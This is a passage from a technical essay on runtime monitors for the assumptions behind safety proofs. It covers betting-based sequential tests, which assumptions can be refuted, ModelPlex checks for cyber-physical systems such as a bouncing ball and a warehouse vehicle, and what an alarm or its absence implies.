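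The remedy is to split the starting wealth, for example by putting half on the bet for 0.3 and half on the bet for 0.12. The combined bet is still fair. Starting with half the wealth delays the alarm by at most about five messages if the rate is 0.3, and by about 330 if it is 0.12. The monitor can also divide its wealth among infinitely many bets, such as one for each fraction between 0.1 and 1, as long as the shares add up to 1. This gives a power-one test against every constant loss rate above 0.1.

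A fault that starts late causes a similar problem. Suppose the network loses one in ten of the first 1,000 messages and three in ten after that. During the first phase, the logarithm of the wealth in the bet for 0.3 falls to about −116. The monitor then needs almost 800 more messages to make up for this and reach the threshold.

Here the monitor can split its wealth by starting time, with a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) for the bet that begins at message k. These shares add up to 1. The share that starts at message 1,001 is about one millionth, but it lost nothing in the first phase, so the alarm comes about 120 messages after the fault.

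The delay still grows slowly the later the fault begins. An engineer can avoid this by accepting a weaker guarantee, which *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) studies alongside power-one tests. It limits the probability of a false alarm within the first n observations to n/γ, for a chosen number γ, so false alarms become likely over a very long run. In return, the delay is roughly ln γ divided by the growth rate, no matter when the fault begins. If γ is one million, a change to a loss rate of 0.3 would take roughly 90 messages to detect.

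### Open and closed sets of distributions

When observations are drawn independently from one fixed but unknown distribution, an assumption is a set of distributions. Genin and Kelly call such a set statistically verifiable if, for every α > 0, some method meets two conditions. If the true distribution is outside the set, the method's probabilities of wrongly concluding that it is inside sum to at most α over all sample sizes. If the true distribution is inside the set, the method eventually settles on that conclusion with probability one.

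Whether a set of distributions is verifiable depends on which distributions are close to each other. In the weak topology, a sequence of distributions approaches a limit if the probability of every event that a measurement can decide approaches its probability under the limit. For example, distributions with loss rates of 0.11, 0.101, 0.1001 and so on approach the distribution with a loss rate of 0.1.

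Genin and Kelly prove that a set of distributions is statistically verifiable exactly when it is open in the weak topology. The theorem requires a distance between outcomes and a countable collection of basic regions whose boundaries have probability zero. Both conditions hold trivially when the only outcomes are that a message is lost or delivered.

An assumption is therefore statistically refutable exactly when it is closed. "The loss rate is at most 0.1" is closed, but "the loss rate is below 0.1" is not, because a rate of exactly 0.1 violates it while rates arbitrarily close to 0.1 satisfy it. "The loss rate is exactly 0.1" is closed but not open, so data can refute it but never verify it. Genin and Kelly's example is a coin with a bias of exactly 0.5.

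One half of the proof shows that a verifiable set must be open. If a set is not open, it contains a distribution that is the limit of distributions outside it. Suppose a method converges to the conclusion that the true distribution is in the set when the data come from this limit. At some sample size, it must then reach that conclusion with probability above α. The probability is almost the same under distributions close enough to the limit, so it also exceeds α under some distribution outside the set, where the conclusion is false.

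The other half constructs a method. To verify that an event has a probability above b, the method waits until the event's share among n observations exceeds b by at least

tₙ = √(ln(π²n²/6α) / 2n).

If the event's probability is at most b, this happens at sample size n with probability at most 6α/(π²n²), and these bounds sum to α over all n. Since the margin tₙ shrinks to zero, the method also settles on every true hypothesis of this form. Every open set can be built from such hypotheses by joining finitely many with "and" and countably many with "or", and Genin and Kelly show that both operations preserve verifiability.

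The method in this proof is slower than the best bet. At level 0.01 and a loss rate of 0.3, its margin is small enough after about 200 messages, while the best bet needs 30. At a loss rate of 0.12, the method needs about 32,000 messages and the best bet needs 2,200.

### When a power-one test exists

Ramdas gives an exact condition for independent observations with a fixed distribution, and it requires no topology. A power-one test against a set of alternatives exists if and only if there is a countable list of events, each concerning a finite number of observations, such that for every alternative, at least one event is more probable under that alternative than under any distribution the assumption permits.

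Given a power-one test of level α, the list consists of the events "the test raises an alarm within n observations" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Under the assumption, each event has probability at most α. Under an alternative, the probability rises towards 1 as n grows, so it exceeds α for some n.

In the other direction, Ramdas turns the events into bets. For an event on the list that concerns n observations, the monitor cuts the record into blocks of n observations. It multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(1 − b) if the event occurs in a block and by 1 − λb if it doesn't, where b is the event's greatest probability under the assumption and λ is a small positive number. The bet is fair because the expected gain is never positive under the assumption. If the event's true probability is above b, the wealth grows exponentially when λ is small enough, because the average gain is proportional to λ and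 the loss from random fluctuations only to λ².

The event and λ that will work are unknown in advance, so the monitor splits its wealth among all the events and all suitable fractions λ. At least one share grows without limit and eventually lifts the total to 1/α. The list has to be countable because a finite amount can't be divided into uncountably many positive shares. The proof also shows that if a power-one test exists at one level, one exists at every level.

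A list for the message-loss assumption needs only one event, "the network loses the message". The assumption allows this event a probability of at most b = 0.1, and setting λ = 20/9 gives a factor of 3 when the message is lost and 7/9 when it is not.

Refuting some assumptions takes more than one observation. Suppose a sensor measures a fixed object, and the assumption is that it always returns the same value, which could be any number from 0 to 1. The alternatives are all distributions that are not concentrated on a single value. One reading cannot refute this assumption, because whatever value it takes is certain under one of the permitted distributions. Two readings are enough, because the event "the readings differ" has probability zero under the assumption and positive probability under every alternative.

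This kind of alarm is never false, but it can take a long time to occur. If the sensor returns a second value once in 1,000 readings, the probability that two readings differ is only about 0.2%.

If readings can take only countably many values, as in a digital log, Ramdas proves that one power-one test covers all alternatives if and only if the set of permitted distributions is closed, meaning that no alternative is a limit of permitted distributions. When this holds, bets on two readings at a time are always enough, as long as the monitor can choose a separate factor for each pair of values.

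For readings on a continuous scale, an assumption can be refuted if it is weakly compact, meaning that every sequence of distributions in it has a subsequence that converges weakly to a distribution in it. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Power-one sequential tests for $\mathcal{P}$ against $\mathcal{P}^c$*, prove that one test then has power one against every distribution outside the assumption. They surround each alternative with a small ball of distributions. Under the assumption, the probability that the observed frequencies fall into that ball decreases exponentially with the number of observations. Countably many balls cover all the alternatives, so the test can give each ball a share of the permitted false-alarm probability.

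Weak compactness is not necessary. In one of Ram and Ramdas's examples, the assumption is that each reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1/k, for some unknown whole number k, but in reality every reading is 0. Under the assumption, the first seven readings are all 0 with probability 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. A monitor that raises an alarm when this happens therefore has a level below 0.01 and is certain to detect this alternative.

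This is consistent with Genin and Kelly's theorem, even though the assumption is not closed (as k grows, the permitted distributions converge weakly to the one that always gives 0). The theorem covers only tests that measurements of finite precision can carry out, and no such measurement can distinguish exactly 0 from every tiny positive value. The seven-zeros test requires the monitor to recognise an exact zero, so the theorem does not cover it.

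### Assumptions that no test can refute

Suppose the assumption is "the loss rate is below 0.1" and the true rate is exactly 0.1. The assumption permits rates arbitrarily close to the true one in KL divergence, and Ram and Ramdas prove that no power-one test exists in such a case. For any number of messages n, some permitted rate is so close to 0.1 that the two can hardly be distinguished from n messages, so the monitor is almost equally likely to raise an alarm by message n under either rate. Under the permitted rate, that probability is at most α. This holds for every n, so the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most α even though the assumption is false.

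A test can also be impossible when every permitted distribution is far from the truth. In one of Ramdas's examples, each observation contains infinitely many bits. The assumption is that one unspecified bit is stuck at 1 and the others are fair coin tosses. In reality, all the bits are fair.

If the stuck bit's position is known, the first 0 there refutes the assumption. If there are finitely many possible positions, the monitor can refute the assumption once each has shown a 0. With infinitely many positions, some bits will have shown only 1s after any number of observations, and any of these could be the stuck one. Ramdas proves that no power-one test exists in this last case, although the KL divergence from the truth to each permitted distribution is infinite.

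One test may not cover all the alternatives, even if each has its own power-one test. Ramdas gives an example with readings between 0 and 1. The assumption is that any set of total length zero, such as a single point, carries at most a fixed share of the probability, for example half. The alternatives are all distributions that put their entire probability on one such set. An engineer who knows which set to watch can refute the assumption by counting how many readings fall into it. But there are uncountably many such sets, and no countable list of events covers them all.

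### Dependent observations

These theorems assume independent observations with one fixed distribution, but radio links often lose messages in bursts. The bet against the message-loss assumption doesn't need independence, because the assumption limits the probability of a loss after every history. The bet therefore stays fair whatever happened before, and the level remains 0.01.

A monitor's power, its probability of detecting a false assumption, is harder to guarantee. If one message is lost with probability 0.3 and every other message with probability 0.05, the assumption is false, but no monitor of level 0.01 is certain to detect this. A monitor can detect a violation with probability one only if the violation persists and the monitor's bets exploit it.

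Suppose the network loses a message with probability 0.5 after a loss and 0.05 after a delivery. In the long run it loses one message in eleven, or about 9%. A monitor that bets on every message with factors 3 and 7/9 loses wealth and will probably never raise an alarm. A better monitor bets only on messages that follow a loss, with factors 5 and 5/9, and otherwise leaves its wealth unchanged. It reaches the threshold after about nine such bets, which takes about 100 messages.

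This network violates the message-loss assumption but satisfies the assumption that the long-run share of lost messages is at most 0.1. If losses are independent and the rate is constant, the two assumptions agree, because the long-run share equals the loss rate with probability one. Without these conditions, the long-run version is weaker, and no test can refute it.

A monitor of level α for the long-run version raises an alarm with probability at most α on any network, even one that loses every message. For any n, there could be a second network that behaves identically up to message n and delivers everything afterwards. Its long-run share of losses is zero, so any alarm about it is false, and the monitor raises one with probability at most α. Because the monitor can't distinguish the two networks up to message n, the probability that it raises an alarm by then is at most α on the first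 network too. This holds for every n, so the probability that it ever raises an alarm on the first network is also at most α.

### Betting against a set of transition probabilities

Kurečka and colleagues extend the betting method to robust models with many states and a range of permitted probabilities for each transition. At each step, the monitor chooses a factor for every possible next observation. The bet is fair if the expected factor is at most 1 under every distribution the model permits at that point. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, or immediately if it observes something the model rules out.

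A monitor can construct a fair bet from a suspected distribution by finding the permitted distribution nearest to it in KL divergence. The factor for each outcome is its suspected probability divided by its probability under that nearest distribution. For a suspected loss rate of 0.3, the nearest permitted rate is 0.1, so the factors are again 3 for a loss and 7/9 otherwise. If the suspected rate is permitted, all factors are 1 and the monitor doesn't bet.

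Kurečka and colleagues prove that betting monitors are complete for robust models in which the permitted set after each history is a polytope, meaning all mixtures of finitely many distributions. Lower and upper limits on each probability define such a set. For every monitor of level α, there is a betting monitor of level α that raises its alarm at least as early on every history the model allows. An engineer with such a model can therefore ignore all other kinds of monitor.

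Completeness fails for some other assumptions. Agrawal and colleagues note that no sequence of fair one-step bets can ever gain anything against certain assumptions, although the alternatives are clearly different. One example is the assumption that losses are independent, with a constant but unknown rate. A bet on the next message must be fair for every rate from 0 to 1, so it cannot multiply the stake by more than 1, whether the message is lost or delivered.

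The monitor can still bet on pairs of messages, because under any constant rate "loss, then delivery" is exactly as probable as "delivery, then loss". It can multiply its wealth by 3/2 for the first order and by 1/2 for the second. This bet gains against a network that tends to lose the first message of each pair. In general, tests of such assumptions need an e-process, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value under the assumption is at most 1 whenever the engineer decides to stop. The wealth from fair one-step bets is a special case. Agrawal and colleagues report that e-processes can reproduce every sequential test.

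Robust models avoid this difficulty because their probabilities can change freely within the permitted sets from one step to the next. They cannot express the assumption that the rate is unknown but constant.

### Alignment monitors

A monitor can measure how well a model predicts instead of testing whether the model is true. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) scores each prediction once the next state is known. One option is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened, counting the state that occurred as 1 and the others as 0. Lower scores are better.

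The monitor computes an interval for the model's average expected score so far. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the interval contains the true value at every step of the run. This holds for any environment, without assuming independence or a fixed distribution.

The score is hard to interpret by itself. A model that predicts a loss with probability 0.1 has an expected Brier score of 0.18 if that probability is correct, and 0.5 if the true rate is 0.3. But a perfect model of a fair coin also has an expected score of 0.5. Henzinger and colleagues also offer a differential monitor, which computes an interval for the difference between two models' scores. If the interval excludes zero, one model has predicted better than the other so far.

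They tried this on eight Markov chains from the benchmark collection of the verification tool PRISM. A Markov chain is a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. When they badly distorted a model's probabilities, the monitor ranked the true model above the distorted one after about 30 to 50 observations. When they added moderate noise, the monitor needed about 70 to 105 observations on five of the chains and reached no decision within 1,000 on the other three.

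A third version gives more weight to the predictions that matter for a proof. If a proof relies on the system never leaving a group of safe states, a transition out of the group is much more serious than an unexpected move inside it, and can be given more weight. A test suits the message-loss assumption better than any of these scores, because the assumption permits a range of loss rates and the scores evaluate one prediction at a time. Scores are more useful for choosing between two candidate models.

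### What a monitor can miss

Kurečka and colleagues adapted the scoring method to robust models and found that it can miss an error that affects every step. In their example, an agent moves left or right along a line of 13 cells. In the model, it moves in the intended direction with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85 and otherwise slips the other way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55, both outside the model's range.

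The scoring monitor uses only the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. At the centre of the permitted range, the model predicts a slip with probability 0.25. The true probability is 0.05 for moves to the right and 0.45 for moves to the left. If the agent chooses each direction half the time, the average slip probability is 0.25, so the monitor detects no error however long it runs.

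If the agent instead moves left 90% of the time, the errors no longer cancel and all the monitors can detect the wind. The table shows their average detection times at level 0.05, when each has to learn its bets during the run.

| Monitor | Information it uses | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The true probabilities | about 130 |
| Coordinate-based | The model's predictions and the agent's position | about 350 |
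| Scoring | The model's predictions | about 1,200 |
| Transition-wise | Each combination of cell and move separately | about 2,100 |

The transition-wise monitor is slow because it learns the effect of the wind separately in each cell. The coordinate-based monitor combines the evidence from all cells. It is one version of what Kurečka and colleagues call a mixture of linear monitors, which splits its wealth among 300 randomly chosen betting rules. They prove that the log-wealth of an idealised version, with infinitely many rules, falls behind that of the best single rule by an amount that grows only logarithmically with time.

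The designs were compared on 925 combinations of environment, altered model and permitted range, using 23 environments and 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each combination. In the 148 cases where the model was correct, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the 5% level. Among the about 210,000 runs in which an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm, the mixture monitor missed 5.0%, the scoring monitor 15.8% and the transition-wise monitor 21.5%. The slowest monitor averaged 6.5 milliseconds per step in the most demanding environment, which would be fast enough for the warehouse vehicle.

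On the grid environments, giving the mixture monitor the agent's coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs in which it detected the error. Coordinates help to detect a wind, but they would be less useful for detecting an error that depends on the time of day or on how long the motor has been running. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of error to expect can split the wealth among several monitors that use different information. With ten monitors and equal shares, each has to grow its share by an extra factor of ten, which at level 0.01 increases the time to an alarm by at most about half.

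## What an alarm, or its absence, says about the safety proof

If a braking step is too weak, the vehicle's safety proof no longer applies, but the vehicle may still avoid a crash. Even if every braking step so far has been strong enough, the next one might not be. The engineer has to connect the monitor's verdicts to the steps of the proof to find out what they imply.

### From a safety proof to a condition on measurements

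ModelPlex, the method that Mitsch and Platzer developed for systems with continuous motion, makes this connection. It starts from a proof of a formula of the form

A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S.

Here ctrl is the controller's choice of a command and plant is the physical motion that follows. The star means the two repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that if A holds at the start, S holds after every run of the model. Assumptions about brakes and other physics are part of plant.

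Monitoring S directly would be simpler. But as Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, points out, the system is already unsafe by the time S fails. ModelPlex takes these steps instead:

1. Before the system runs, prove the formula with an invariant J. This is a condition that holds at the start, that every round of ctrl and plant preserves, and that implies S.
2. Write down the condition that some round of the model leads from the previous measurements to the new ones.
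3. Turn this condition, by a proof, into plain arithmetic.
4. In operation, insert each pair of consecutive measurements into the arithmetic formula.
5. If the formula is false, switch to a fallback action.

Mitsch and Platzer illustrate the third step with a program that either adds 1 to a or sets b to some number no greater than 3. If a⁺ and b⁺ are the new values, the monitor checks that either a⁺ = a + 1 and b⁺ = b, or a⁺ = a and b⁺ ≤ 3. For example, if a is 2 and b is 3, the new values 3 and 3 pass, but 2 and 4 fail. The theorem prover KeYmaera X derives such formulas automatically, so the monitor only has to do quick arithmetic at runtime.

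### A monitor for a bouncing ball

In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) analyzes a ball dropped from rest at height H. Its height is x, its upward velocity is v, and gravity is g. When the ball hits the ground, its velocity changes from v to −cv, where c is a damping coefficient. The safety claim is that the height always stays between 0 and H.

To keep the formulas short, Platzer assumes c = 1, which means that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The invariant is then 2gx = 2gH − v² together with x ≥ 0. Since v² is never negative, the height can't exceed H. The monitor for one round of the model is

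2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)² and x ≥ 0 and (x⁺ > 0 and v⁺ ≤ v, or x⁺ = 0 and v⁺ ≥ −v).

The equation expresses conservation of energy. The part in parentheses requires that the upward velocity never increases while the ball is in the air and that the ball leaves the ground at least as fast as it was falling at the previous measurement. The table applies the equation to a ball dropped from 5 m, with g = 10 m/s² and one measurement taken exactly at the bounce.

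| Consecutive measurements | 2g(x⁺ − x) | v² − (v⁺)² | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 m at rest to 3.75 m, falling at 5 m/s | −25 | −25 | passes |
| From 3.75 m to the ground, rebounding at 10 m/s | −75 | −75 | passes |
| From 3.75 m to the ground, rebounding at 8 m/s | −75 | −39 | fails |

Real balls lose speed, as in the last row, so the monitor raises an alarm at the first bounce. Platzer concludes that c = 1 is unrealistic. The slower ball rises only to 3.2 m, though, so it stays below 5 m. The alarm is correct, because the ball doesn't fit the model, but the safety claim is still true.

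The claim only needs c to lie between 0 and 1. The invariant then becomes 2gx ≤ 2gH − v², and the new monitor accepts any rebound speed from 0 to 10 m/s in the last row. It would still reject 11 m/s, which would send the ball up to 6.05 m.

Mitsch and Platzer relax monitors in a similar way when the equations of motion have no convenient solution. The monitor then checks only that the measurements stay within the regions used in the safety proof. The system may leave the modelled path as long as the deviation doesn't affect the proof.

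### What a satisfied check guarantees

The central theorem about ModelPlex is that if J holds at one measurement and the check succeeds, J also holds at the next. In the words of *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, the new state "inherits the safety proof". If J held at the start and every check since has succeeded, the system is safe now. It will remain safe for as long as it behaves like the model, which the theorem can't guarantee.

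The theorem applies only if the system starts in a state that satisfies A, the quantities that the model treats as constant stay constant, and the monitor measures everything that the model changes. If the sensors are inexact, their errors must also stay within the bounds that the proof allows for.

The monitor also does not observe the system between measurements. Mitsch and Platzer note that the checks detect deviations only at the sampling points, unless something limits how far the system can stray from the model. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that periodic checks alone cannot protect an assumption that can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action.

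Finally, a computer has to evaluate the formula correctly. ModelPlex formulas use exact real numbers, and rounding alone could make an equation like the one for the ball evaluate as false. Platzer describes a tool called VeriPhy that translates the monitors into machine code and proves each stage of the translation correct.

### Commands that can be withheld and events that have happened

A controller's bad decision does no harm until it reaches the motor or valve. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, a water tank's controller chooses the inflow at least once every ε seconds. To prevent an overflow, the inflow must not exceed the remaining room divided by ε. If there is room for half a litre, ε is one second and the controller chooses one litre per second, the monitor can reject the command before the valve moves.

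The fallback can be any action that passes the controller's check, such as closing the valve. Mitsch and Platzer prove that replacing the command with the fallback preserves J, provided the motion that follows fits the model. The controller can be a black box. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses ModelPlex to monitor a neural network that drives a car. In a simpler example from the same paper, the monitor accepts a new velocity v⁺ only if p + Tv⁺ > 0, so that the car's position p is still positive after time T.

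Suppose the controller makes a permitted choice, but the pipe delivers twice as much water as it should. The monitor can detect this only from the next measurement, when the water is already in the tank. For such cases, Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback would have preserved J if it had acted from the last good measurement, but that moment has passed by the time the alarm is raised. To guarantee safety after the alarm, we need a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model, and enough safety margin to absorb that deviation.

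The warehouse vehicle can have both problems. If it has 0.90 m of clear floor and the controller orders another step at full speed, only 0.70 m would remain, less than the 0.77 m the proof cautiously allows for stopping. The monitor can replace the order with full braking. But if the brakes then remove only 0.2 m/s per step, the vehicle may need 1.10 m to stop. The obvious fallback is full braking, which uses the same worn brakes. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* warns against fallbacks whose guarantees depend on the premise that has just failed.

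If the engineer can show that even worn brakes always remove at least 0.2 m/s per step, and the vehicle always keeps 1.30 m clear, full braking remains a safe fallback. The safety claim then depends on the 0.2 m/s minimum, and an alarm at 0.3 m/s becomes a maintenance warning.

Another solution is to prepare the fallback before anything goes wrong. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan at every step, and both begin with the same action. If the monitor detects a perception fault one step later, the system has already taken the fallback plan's first action and can continue with the rest. The recovery policy at the end of the fallback plan uses only measurements that don't depend on the faulty perception.

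*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a required response and a deadline for every monitored condition. When the assumption is that at most four stale readings occur in a row, a fifth requires an immediate response because the vehicle may have only 3 cm to spare.

### Alarms about component contracts

An alarm refutes an assumption only if the monitor checks that assumption. Sokolsky and colleagues place their monitor inside a component's code, where it receives the input only after a software library has processed it. In their program for computing the length of a journey, the library may discard line breaks. The monitor therefore checks an "internal assumption" about the numbers the program receives rather than the contract's assumption about the input format.

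Besides proving the contract, they therefore need to prove before deployment that every input satisfying the contract's assumption also passes the monitor. They describe the input format and the monitor as state machines, add the library's effects to the monitor's machine, and check that it accepts everything the format allows. If it does, every alarm means that an input violated the contract's assumption.

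The proof doesn't show that every violation causes an alarm. Sokolsky and colleagues compare two versions of the program and two changes to the input that each violate the contract's assumption.

| Version of the program | Each position gains an altitude | The line breaks disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Reads number by number | Wrong result, alarm likely | Correct result, no alarm |
| Reads line by line | Correct result, no alarm | Wrong result, no alarm |

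In the top left case, the program reads the altitude as the next time stamp and the time stamp as a latitude, which will probably be out of range. In the bottom right case, the program ignores all but the first position, and the monitor could detect the loss if the input ended with a count of the positions.

An engineer can find the undetected violations by comparing the two state machines. Sokolsky and colleagues expect it to be harder to tell which of them are harmful.

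### When a failed assumption predicts a failure

The ball's failed assumption didn't predict a safety failure. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, give conditions under which a failed assumption does:

- If the model cannot produce the actual run, the run is safe with probability at most e₁.
- If the model can produce the run but the run violates the assumption, it is safe with probability at most e₂.

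They call a model or an assumption "safety-relevant" if it meets its condition. If both conditions hold, a run that the proof doesn't cover is safe with probability at most e₁ + e₂. To prove this, they divide the safe runs outside the proof into those the model can produce and those it can't, and add the two bounds. No run belongs to both groups, so the probability is a weighted average and can't exceed the larger of e₁ and e₂. For example, with e₁ = 0.05 and e₂ = 0.15, their bound is 0.20, but 0.15 is also a valid bound.

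For the ball with c = 1, nearly every real ball falls outside the model and is still safe, so e₁ would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless.

The assumption behind a proof is often too complex for a single monitor. Ruchkin and colleagues split it into parts joined by "and", "or" and "not". The combination must imply the original assumption, so that it never holds when the original assumption fails. For example, if a proof needs only one of two sensors to work, the parts are joined by "or".

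Each part has its own monitor, which estimates the probability, or confidence, that the part holds. The engineer calibrates each monitor on recorded data, so that about 80% of the cases given a confidence of 0.8 satisfy the assumption. The simplest way to combine the confidences of parts joined by "and" is to multiply them. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, which is correct if the parts are independent.

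The tests used two simulated systems controlled by neural networks. One is a car with a weak engine that has to gain momentum to climb a hill. The other is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and has a 33% chance of a stuck fin. Each system has two assumptions. The first is about state and sensor noise for the car, and about position and heading for the underwater vehicle. The second is that the system behaves as its model predicts. The table gives each monitor's accuracy as the probability that it assigns higher confidence to a random safe case than to a random unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

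| | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety property | Reaches the hilltop within 110 steps | Stays 10 to 50 m from the pipeline for the next 30 s |
| Runs | 2,002 | 194 |
| Safe although the assumptions failed | 18% | 6% |
| Accuracy of the two separate monitors | 0.70 and 0.67 | 0.80 and 0.66 |
| Accuracy of their product | 0.78 | 0.82 |

So a failed assumption predicted failure fairly well in both systems, and the product predicted safety better than either monitor alone. But at the confidence level where its error was largest, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both systems. More cautious calibration removed this error for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidences as an early warning, not to make the final decision about whether a system is safe.

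One of their theorems shows why high confidence is easier to justify than an alarm. If the combined monitor overstates the probability that the assumptions hold by at most e, it also overstates the probability of safety by at most e, because the safety proof rules out unsafe runs when the assumptions hold. Predicting a failure from low confidence also requires e₁ and e₂ to be small, and the safety proof provides no evidence that they are.

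### What alarms and silence show for each class

The table below applies when the trace is accurate and the monitor works correctly. "Silence" means no alarm so far.

| Class of assumption | What an alarm shows | What silence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Refutable | The assumption is false | No violation has occurred so far |
| Partly refutable | The assumption is false | No detectable violation has occurred, but the assumption may fail in a way that never triggers an alarm |
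| Confirmable but never refutable | No alarm is possible | Nothing, unless the verdict is "satisfied", which is final |
| Checkable only in the limit | The current verdict is "fails", which may change | The current verdict is "holds", which may change |
| About hidden quantities | No permitted hidden values explain the record, so the assumption or the model is false | At least one permitted explanation remains |
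| Probabilistic | The assumption is false or an unlikely event has occurred | Any violation may be too small, too recent or of a kind the monitor detects poorly |

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence for an assumption that has hardly been tested. The braking assumption concerns only full-brake steps, so if a vehicle hasn't braked fully all morning, the monitor raises no alarm about the brakes, but they haven't been tested. Logging the number of full-brake steps along with the verdict would show this.

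If a probabilistic assumption is true, a monitor with a level of 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, but this doesn't make an alarm 99% likely to be right. Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles and the message-loss assumption is false for only one of them. The monitors may raise about ten false alarms and one correct one, so a given alarm would be right only about one time in eleven. Evidence far beyond the threshold is more convincing. For example, if the assumption is true, the monitor's wealth reaches 15,300 with probability at most 1/15,300.

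The next table applies this to the vehicle's assumptions as originally written, with no background assumption except the braking model for the load.

| Assumption | What an alarm shows | What silence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | A full-brake step removed less than 0.3 m/s, so the proof no longer covers the vehicle | Every full-brake step so far was strong enough |
| Fresh readings | No final alarm is possible | Nothing; the five-step deadline that replaces this assumption can raise one |
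| Link | No final alarm is possible | Nothing, but by the closure argument the safety claim doesn't need this assumption |
| Acknowledgement | No alarm is possible | Nothing until an acknowledgement arrives, which confirms the assumption |
| Load | The load exceeds 50 kg or the brakes produce less than 600 newtons | After a full-brake step that didn't stop the vehicle, the load may still be as high as 70 kg; without one, it may be anything |
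| Message loss | The probability of a loss has exceeded 0.1, or an event with a probability of at most 1% has occurred | The loss rate may be slightly too high, or may have risen only recently |

### Common misreadings

Treating "undecided" as "satisfied" is a mistake. If a control panel showed a green light for everything except "violated", the link to the server would look healthy even if no acknowledgement ever arrived. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* recommends classifying each condition as established, violated or unknown, and counts a condition as unknown when the evidence for it is missing, stale or ambiguous.

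The best verdict a monitor can give on the braking assumption is "undecided", because the brakes could always fail later, so an operator can't wait for "satisfied". A useful control panel would show the verdict, whether an alarm is still possible, and how often the assumption has been tested.

An alarm can show that an assumption is false even when the vehicle is still safe. If a full-brake step removes 0.29 m/s instead of the assumed 0.3, the braking assumption is false, but at that rate the cautious stopping distance grows only from 0.77 m to 0.79 m. With one step of delay, the vehicle needs just under 1 m of clear floor. If it always keeps 1.30 m clear, the assumption was stronger than the safety claim required.

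The engineer can then redo the proof with a weaker assumption. A single measurement of 0.29 doesn't show that the next one won't be lower, so the new assumption should use a lower figure, perhaps 0.2. The vehicle may well be safe in the meantime, but no proof covers it until the new one is complete.
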